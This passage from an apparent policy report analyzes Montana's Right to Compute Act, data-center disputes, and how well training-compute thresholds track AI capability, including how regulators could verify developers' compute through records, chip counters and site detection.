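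Montana did not define "consequential decision". In Colorado's 2024 law, the phrase meant decisions about a person's access to things such as jobs, loans and housing. A program that balances a power grid or opens a dam's gates makes no such decisions, so under Colorado's definition Montana's duty would apply to almost nothing. A court should probably give the words their ordinary meaning, which would cover opening a dam's gates, but the dam's operator cannot be sure in advance that a court will do so.

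The amendments also left the first compelling interest on the list broader than the duty to have a risk policy. The interest still refers to any "artificial intelligence system", while the duty covers only critical ones. A state agency could therefore have a recognized interest in requiring risk policies from operators the act exempts from that duty.

### The model bill and other states

In August 2025, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, adopted a model bill called the *Right to Compute Act*. It copies Montana's test and definition of computational resources but omits the operator's duty and the definition of AI. This supports the view that Montana needed the narrower term "AI" only for that duty. The model bill still lists risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling interest, so a state that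 adopted it could require those policies in a separate law.

New Hampshire considered a right to compute twice. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment on January 7, 2026, after a committee had opposed it 17 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*. An ordinary bill, HB 1124, added the state's constitutional right to privacy to the legal basis and passed the House in March, after a committee had supported it 15 to 0. The Senate sent the bill for further study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law. The House may have treated the two proposals differently because a constitutional amendment is harder to undo.

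Ohio's HB 392, introduced in 2025, combines a right to compute with risk policies for critical infrastructure, as Montana did. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

### The case for a right to compute

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, gives the fullest defense of these laws in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley argues that the law should punish harmful conduct and leave general-purpose tools alone, partly because technical requirements go out of date faster than rules about conduct. Casey and Lemley use similar reasoning when they advise regulating "verbs, not nouns." Barkley also expects a presumption in favor of computing to attract investment. NetChoice, a technology industry group, adds that compliance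 costs can amount to a ban even when legislators did not intend one.

Supporters deny that the laws protect wrongdoers. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* points out that governments could still act against fraud, illegal deepfakes and data-center nuisances. Barkley describes the right as forbidding only "broad, preemptive bans on tools", but the Montana act's list of government actions includes conditions, tests and permits, so it can also apply to much milder measures.

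Barkley's main example of a threat is Biden's executive order, whose compute thresholds Barkley calls arbitrary. A state act could not have blocked that order, because it was federal. Punishing conduct afterwards is also a weak answer to the dangers the order named, since prosecution does little good once someone has used a model to make a biological weapon.

### Data centers and the first lawsuit

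In Montana, the dispute has been more about data centers than AI models. Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Yellowstone County, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's voters. County officials were unsure whether they could regulate the project. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the commission's chair, Mark Morse, as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." Kaplow identifies this kind of uncertainty as a drawback of standards.

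Despite the uncertainty, Missoula County's commissioners unanimously approved a one-year pause on new and expanding data centers in July 2026, the first by any Montana county, according to Montana Public Radio. They had to begin a study within 30 days to verify that there was an emergency. In November they accepted the study and ordered new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). Butte-Silver Bow County voted in September to have its attorney draft a similar pause.

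The county's pause did not cover the city of Missoula, which broadened its own definition of "data center" in October to close what its staff called a "loophole". CubCloud AI, a local company that wanted to expand, sued the city on November 4. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) quotes CubCloud's lawyer, Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, who argues that restrictions broad enough to include the company cannot be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution. No ruling had been reported by early December.

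The act's test appears to cover rules on data centers, because the act lists data-center nuisance as a compelling interest, which would otherwise be unnecessary. This weakens the city's possible argument that zoning limits where a company may compute, not whether it may. The argument is also weak because the city's code allows data centers only in heavy industrial districts and the city has none, so a company needs a rezoning to build anywhere in the city. If CubCloud's facility is small and quiet, the city will have difficulty explaining why noise limits would not have been enough.

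The county's pause has a better chance. It is temporary, a study supports it, and noise and water pollution fit the nuisance category. Still, a developer could argue that the county should have set conditions for each project while it wrote its rules. After a developer sued it for $100 million, Hill County, Texas, replaced its two-week-old moratorium with a checklist for developers, according to The Texas Tribune.

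A size threshold would also make the definition fit the law's purpose better. According to the North Dakota Legislature, New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to pause state permits for data centers with peak demand above 20 megawatts. Electricity demand is a poor guide to what the computers do, but it is closely related to the burden on the grid, so it suits this purpose better than FLOP per second would.

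### Would a compute threshold survive?

Suppose a Montana agency required developers to publish a safety plan for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency could argue that the act does not apply because publishing a plan does not restrict anyone's use of a computer. If a court disagreed, preventing mass casualties would surely be a compelling interest, even though the act does not list it. The agency could also argue that its threshold exempts thousands of small developers, and that testing every model would be more restrictive.

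A rule that prohibited training above 10^26 operations without a license would be much harder to defend. The agency would have to show that the rule was necessary even though it would stop harmless large models. The rule would also miss dangerous small models, and courts often treat such gaps as a sign that a government is not really pursuing the interest it claims. The two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommend, in which lasting restrictions depend on test results, would have a better chance of being upheld.

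### The four test cases under Montana's act

The bank's logistic regression is a computational resource under Montana's act, whether or not it counts as machine learning. The bank needs no risk policy under the act because the model doesn't control critical infrastructure. If a Montana city copied New York City's law on hiring software and applied it to lending, the bank could demand that the city justify the required audits. The act doesn't list preventing discrimination as a compelling government interest, but a court could well find that it is one.

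The general-purpose model meets both definitions. Its developer has no duty merely for training it, because the duty applies to the organization that uses AI to control a facility. A power company that used the model only to answer customers' questions could rely on the chatbot exclusion. If the company let the model operate the grid, it would probably lose that exclusion and would then have to determine whether the model made "consequential decisions".

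The distilled model has the same protection and could bring the same duty, because neither definition depends on the amount of training compute.

The cluster of 100,000 chips is a computational resource but not an AI system. Its operator has no duty under the act and can challenge a local rule that restricts the cluster. A Montana county could still limit the noise from the cluster's fans. The protection extends to an owner's "invitees", a word that usually refers to people an owner allows onto land but might include customers who rent the chips. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, the cluster needs 100 megawatts, five times the threshold in New York's bill.

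## How well training compute has tracked capability, 2024 to 2026

A legislature choosing a compute threshold needs evidence that training compute tracks what models can do, and a Montana agency would need the same evidence to defend a threshold in court. Evidence published since 2024 suggests that these thresholds fail in two ways. Cheaper chips let more developers train ordinary models with over 10^26 operations, which makes a threshold over-inclusive. Better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations, which makes it under-inclusive. Both problems can occur at once, and changing the threshold reduces one only by making the other worse.

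### From compute to loss, and from loss to ability

Scaling laws are the best evidence in favor of compute thresholds. As Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), a model's "loss", a measure of its errors in predicting text, follows a power law. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, whether the developer starts from 10^22 operations or 10^25.

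Lawmakers, though, care about what a model can do, and loss measures that only indirectly. Companies rarely publish loss figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI released them for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code.

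That stage makes a large difference. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Ranking these models by loss would therefore put some of them in the wrong order.

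*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after pre-training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better methods or more compute might explain this. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power together. We can't tell from the loss figures alone how much research and compute each contributed.

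### Hooker's critique

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who had already questioned the threshold in Biden's order, made the first full case against compute thresholds. According to *Beyond Training*, Hooker argued that thresholds assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability, which the evidence does not support, and that they do not account for techniques that improve a model's answers after training. Hooker added that risk does not rise consistently with compute, so a model trained with more compute may be less dangerous than one trained with less.

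According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A compute threshold would treat the two models the same.

Hooker's objection is weaker for models of the same generation. When developers use similar methods, the one with more compute usually gets the better model, which is all Heim and Koessler claimed in defending thresholds. But a statute stays in force for years, so a threshold chosen for one generation of models also applies to later ones.

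### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for pre-training had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from February 2026, shows a faster decline because it also covers training after pre-training. Anson Ho, who wrote it, guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

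If the required compute halves every h months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 × 2^(−t/h) FLOP after t months. With a halving time of eight months, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23, over three years, to 4.4×10^24 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for other halving times.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
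| 2024, slow end (14 months) | 1.8-fold | 1.7×10^25 |
| 2024, central (8 months) | 2.8-fold | 4.4×10^24 |
| 2024, fast end (5 months) | 5.3-fold | 6.8×10^23 |
| 2026, slow end | 2-fold | 1.3×10^25 |
| 2026, best guess | 10-fold | 10^23 |
| 2026, fast end | 50-fold | 8×10^20 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the original model using computing power equal to about a sixth of the threshold. At the central rate of 2024, the matching model would also be below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At Ho's best guess, training that model would cost about $70,000 in chip time at the prices Clark used. The last row is hard to believe, because it implies that a few hundred dollars would buy what had recently cost about $70 million.

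The range is wide because the data are poor. Researchers need each model's training compute, test scores and release date, but companies often keep the compute secret. One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line through them. With so few models, a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold.

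The other method is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and time. In a paper he co-wrote, Ho used an equation that wrongly assumed every company's methods were equally good at any given moment. He reports a critic's finding that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Other recent estimates mostly agree that progress is fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but called this method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. These figures are about catching up with an older model, which is the right comparison for a law about a particular dangerous ability, but they do not show how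 much compute the next leading model will need.

### Can the fall continue?

The table applies the same rate every year, which may be a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may therefore have come from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

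If this is right, a small developer gets less from each improvement than a large one, and the requirement should fall more slowly as training runs shrink. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolated the results to 10^23.

One experiment supports the slower rates at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out post-training and companies' private data, so leading developers have probably improved faster.

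Patel and Han's result also matters for laws that count training operations. A developer who replaces messy web pages with carefully selected text can train a better model with the same number of operations, and a compute threshold would treat both models the same.

Legislators should probably plan for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall at least twofold a year, and be ready for tenfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. It warns that lowering the threshold may not be enough in the long run, because developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, regulating through compute would probably become infeasible.

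### Reasoning training

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers have since put much more effort into reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, with techniques such as reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's o1 was an early example of a large gain in capability from little extra training compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics test rose from 50 to 95 percent. Some of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer before answering, but Epoch AI thinks the same extra training compute would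 have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and adds 10 percent for reasoning training. The total, 9.9×10^25, is still below the American threshold, although the reasoning training may have changed the model's abilities more than the last several months of pre-training could have. Ho cites another estimate that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient on some tests. On those tests, a model trained with 10^25 operations could then match one trained with 10^26 operations and no reasoning training.

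Reasoning training is also one reason a company's newer model can be more capable but use less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A developer could therefore move from a model above a compute threshold to a more capable one below it without trying to evade the law.

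Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. A compute threshold may therefore have remained a better proxy for some abilities than for others.

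This problem could partly shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. The joint article reports that this compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months and might soon make up most of the total. California and the EU count it toward their thresholds, so more reasoning models would cross them as it grew. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training compute looks worse because it would leave this growth out. But these laws weight every operation equally, and an operation spent on reasoning training may add far more capability than one spent on pre-training.

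### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

In distillation, the large model is called the "teacher" and the small one the "student". According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. If a developer distilled the general-purpose model in the test cases, which took 3×10^26 FLOP, as efficiently, the student would need 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. The distilled model in the test cases took only 10^24 FLOP, a much larger saving than DistilBERT's, so that test case also assumes some of the other improvements described above.

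Three kinds of computation contribute to a student model's abilities: training the teacher model, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student. Laws usually count only the last, though the EU also counts the compute used to produce outputs that the developer keeps private. If researchers likewise record only the student's training, their efficiency estimates can attribute the saving to a better training method when much of it comes from the teacher's compute.

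Distillation requires someone to first train a large teacher model, and the law may well cover that developer. Covering the teacher's developer helps little if the student model's developer is a different company or is outside the country.

Developers use models in training in other ways too. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text generated by a stronger model, and generating that text took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training phi-4. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate practice environments, including tasks, tools and grading rules. Many companies also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited such a system with helping them reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU doesn't count the computation used to train these auxiliary models, although their training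 can affect the result a good deal.

### Computation after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more computing power for inference. The model may reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that, with enough inference compute, an ability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the actual reduction must differ from task to task.

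The same paper lists four ways to produce a highly capable model below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- using unusually large amounts of inference compute

Inference compute is the hardest of these for current laws to handle because it adds nothing to the training total. None of the regimes the paper compares (the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code) attaches a duty to it. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois don't count it either.

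Unlike training, inference costs money every time someone uses the model. A company with millions of customers may not be able to afford to run the model for an hour on each request, but someone who wants help with one cyberattack would have to pay for only a few such requests. Extra inference is therefore a bigger problem for laws about catastrophic misuse than for laws about ordinary products.

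Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code made a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to external tools and databases. Neither change required more training compute. Someone other than the original developer can add the tools, possibly long after the developer has worked out whether the law applies.

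### DeepSeek's low-compute models

In January 2025, only months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1's performance. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens, puts V3's training compute at about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

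DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 10 to 71 percent. Including V3's pre-training, the total compute was about 4×10^24 FLOP, which is 40 percent of the EU's threshold and 4 percent of California's.

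R1 was the kind of model that legislators had expected a compute threshold to catch, since it nearly matched one of the leading models of its time. It was not necessarily dangerous, because a good score in mathematics does not show that a model can help with a weapon. The European Commission could have dealt with a similar model by designating it. California's law has no such procedure, so its coverage would have depended on whether the developer had larger models.

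### Too many models above the line

Over-inclusion is easier to forecast than under-inclusion because it depends mostly on spending and hardware. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run in each future year from investment, the price of computing power and the length of training. It assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was from 2010 to 2024. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training.

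| By | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP (median forecast) | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | |
| 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

"Notable" models are those that set records, attract many citations or users, or otherwise matter historically. The forecast counts a model and its later post-trained versions once, so a regulator that treated each version separately would have more to examine. In tests on past data, the method's two-year forecasts were off by an average of five models, which is large relative to a count of ten but small relative to 235.

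The EU's lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed it by the end of 2028. If the EU's model-evaluation unit still had 36 people then, each would be responsible for roughly three to eight models.

The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and warns that it blurs the distinction between a few exceptional models and the rest. The concern is fair, but the number of models overstates the burden, because one company may train ten of them and use the same safety plan for all. California also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The main problem is therefore cost. Regulators can see over-inclusion happening because the developers come forward, but they get no such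 notice of capable models below the threshold.

### A threshold tied to the largest model

A legislature could set the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far, so that it would rise automatically. This would keep the regulator's work manageable. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, only 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while hundreds would have passed 10^26 operations by then. Older models would also stop counting as "frontier" as the largest runs grew.

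The largest run in Epoch AI's data is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would be 5×10^25. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would rise 25-fold in two years, to 1.25×10^27. If the compute needed for a given dangerous ability halved every eight months, it would fall to one-eighth over the same period. The compute needed for that ability would then be 200 times smaller relative to the threshold.

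A relative threshold therefore controls the number of models covered but misses more of the dangerous ones each year. It would also be hard to obey, because companies keep their training totals secret, and a developer could not calculate a threshold set at a tenth of a competitor's total. Some authority would have to collect the totals and publish the threshold. One company's very large training run could also release all its rivals from the law, even though their models had not changed.

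The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition based on capabilities, and wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write it with the private sector's advice and update it regularly. This would avoid the problem of rising compute if the definition named particular dangerous abilities rather than comparing each model with the best of its day, which is what Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act does.

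### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some had used considerably less compute than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had been recommending a lower threshold since June.

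The disclosure is stronger evidence of under-inclusion than DeepSeek's R1, because it concerns a leading developer's main products. It also casts some doubt on the counts of models above the threshold, since outsiders have to estimate most companies' compute totals from indirect evidence. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at 1.5×10^26 FLOP but labeled the figure speculative. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, was based on little more than a remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. McCandlish's statement covers only 2026, so it does not show that these figures were wrong, but McCandlish thought people generally overestimated Anthropic's use of compute.

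The largest models may be important exceptions. In a discussion started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov guessed that training the first Fable 5 model took 3×10^26 FLOP and that newer methods need about a third as much. If so, matching that model would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and the strongest models may be close to the threshold.

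McCandlish confirmed that the totals include post-training, according to backslashN. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had left out reinforcement learning. It leaves open whether they include synthetic data or the training of larger models from which smaller ones may have learned. The totals exclude the computation that models use when they answer, and they cover only Anthropic's models. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so competitors' models of similar ability may well have used more training compute.

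Under California's law, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, and it must then have a safety plan because its revenue is far above $500 million. But the law requires a release report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would owe one for its largest model and could lawfully publish nothing about a model below the threshold, even if that model had also advanced the frontier of capability. In the EU, any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

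McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. If that happens, the eight-month halving time that Epoch AI calculated from models released up to 2023 would be too long to use in deciding how often to revise a threshold.

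## What a regulator can check: compute records and capability tests

Nobody can tell from a finished model how much computation was used to train it. A regulator can only reconstruct the total from records held by the developer and the owner of the chips. When Anthropic disclosed information about its training compute in December 2026, outsiders had to take the company's word for it. Capabilities are easier to recheck, because anyone with enough access can test the model again. But a test can prove only that a model can do a task, not that it can't, and a law about dangerous models also has to deal with models that fail the test.

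| | Training compute | Result of a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows | Roughly, weeks before training; exactly, at the end | Once there is a model to test, and again after each improvement |
| Who holds the evidence | The developer and the owner of the chips | Whoever ran the test |
| What an outsider can verify | Whether different records agree | That the model can do something, rarely that it can't |
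| How a developer could stay under the line | Train with less, or label some computation as something else | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly |

### When a developer knows the total

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, with Heim again a co-author), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how a developer's estimate of training compute becomes more precise as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer is planning its hardware and has only a rough idea of the model's size. It settles the design one to three months ahead, and small trial runs two to six weeks ahead show how well the design scales. Between two weeks and a few days before the start, it commits chips and money to the final run.

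The study recommends that developers notify the regulator at this last stage, when the estimate is reliable and most of the compute has not yet been used. Developers know the exact figure only when the run ends, typically two to six months later.

This timetable assumes one large run with a clear start. A developer that continually updates the same model may have no such start, so the study suggests requiring notice when the developer commits to a plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

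### Checking a developer's own figures

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways of breaking a reporting rule. A developer can report a run but understate it, or not report the run at all.

To catch understatement, the study would require developers to estimate total training compute from both the model's design and the hardware. Suppose a developer reports 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6×10^25 operations. It also reports running 16,000 H100 chips for 80 days at 40 percent of each chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives 4.4×10^25. This gap is unremarkable because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The study would treat a gap of more than tenfold as a sign of non-compliance.

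That test is too loose to catch a developer that used 1.5×10^25 operations but reported 9×10^24. The developer also supplies both sets of inputs, so it could pass by falsifying them consistently. For a third comparison, the regulator could use the power company's bills. The run above would consume about 31 gigawatt-hours at one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. The EU already requires providers to document a model's energy consumption, but it does not require two estimates of compute. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines, lets providers choose any method as long as they document their assumptions.

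A regulator could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. This search would also flag models from unusually efficient developers, such as DeepSeek, so a flag can only be a reason to ask questions. Employees may be a better source of information, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations, according to the study.

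According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a California bill introduced in December 2026 would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources, subject to independent verification.

### What cloud providers and chips could show

Samar Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The table gives the ratings for those most relevant to training compute.

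| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, type of chip, network layout | Deployable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a customer is training a model | Deployable now if customers cooperate; near-term if they don't |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Deployable now, for rough detection |
| Inspection of data centers | What hardware is there | Deployable now |
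| Identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a declared run produced a particular model | Needs research and development |

Cloud records are the most useful existing mechanism because they come from a company other than the developer, but they give only an upper limit on training compute. If a customer rents 50,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, the chips perform 1.7×10^26 operations. If half of this work was inference (answering users' requests), the training total is below 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44 percent of its computing power for inference.

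According to Ansari, software that classifies computing work by signs such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise what they are doing.

The Commission may also lack the legal power to obtain the records. Erben and colleagues report that about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so it would need help from other governments, mainly the United States. Some leading developers also run their own clouds, so their cloud records wouldn't provide an independent check. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud provider for records to prove that they complied. This seems sensible for honest companies, but a regulator most needs to check the dishonest ones.

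Counters built into the chips would measure computing without relying on anyone's records. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to falsify the counts. Other designs would spread small security circuits across the chip, or use a separate guard processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves it. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

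A program that began now would therefore deliver the counters between 2032 and 2034. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3×10^23 by mid-2032. The counters might still be valuable for a treaty between governments that distrust each other, the use Ansari has most in mind. Ansari would accept counters that can be defeated, as long as tampering is costly and leaves traces that inspectors can find. Domestic regulators can do most of what they need with billing records and inspections.

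### Computers that nobody has declared

A developer that hides a whole training run still needs a place to run it. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well governments could enforce a treaty on AI chips, often called GPUs, if the computing power needed to violate the treaty kept shrinking. They conclude that inspectors could still monitor known sites and track newly made chips, but would first lose the ability to find hidden sites, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings.

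Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. Under Clark's assumptions about speed and utilization, a site of that size would need 145 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations and two weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25. The American threshold is therefore close to the limit of what satellites can help enforce, and the European one is probably beyond it.

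Sales records can identify the owners of chips that haven't been located. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but has located sites housing only 15 percent of the total. This gap is worrying for a treaty but matters less for laws like California's, because a company that wants customers has to show its model to the public, and a capable model from a company with no known computers would attract attention.

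### What belongs in the count

Even a perfect record of every operation would not settle which ones to count. Suppose the legal threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer does the following work for one model.

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Final training run | 7×10^25 |
| Earlier run, abandoned | 3×10^25 |
| Generating private training data | 2×10^25 |
| Training a second copy and merging its weights into the first | 2×10^25 |
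| Fine-tuning after release | 5×10^24 |

The three methods give different totals for the same model. California's law counts the final run and the fine-tuning, which total 7.5×10^25. It might also count the second copy as a "material modification", which would bring the total to 9.5×10^25, still below the threshold. The EU's method counts all three plus the generated data, for a total of 1.15×10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything that a project uses, which apparently includes the abandoned run and brings the total to 1.45×10^26.

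The Commission's general rule excludes the computation used in an abandoned training run if the developer kept only the lessons from it, because the run contributed nothing to the final weights. If the developer restarts from the abandoned run's weights, that computation counts. But the rule relies on the developer's description of what it kept, and it makes cloud records less useful, since a regulator can't tell from a bill which runs failed.

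When a model is trained on synthetic data, a regulator has to decide whether to count the computation that produced the data. The Commission counts computation used to generate private synthetic data toward the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but not toward the lower indicator of 10^23, which includes only computation that directly updates the model's weights. One model can therefore have two official totals. *Practical Principles* would also count the teacher models used in distillation, which the Commission leaves out.

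The Commission allows developers to leave repeated calculations out of their compute totals. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so a count taken from the hardware would be a third higher than the formula's result.

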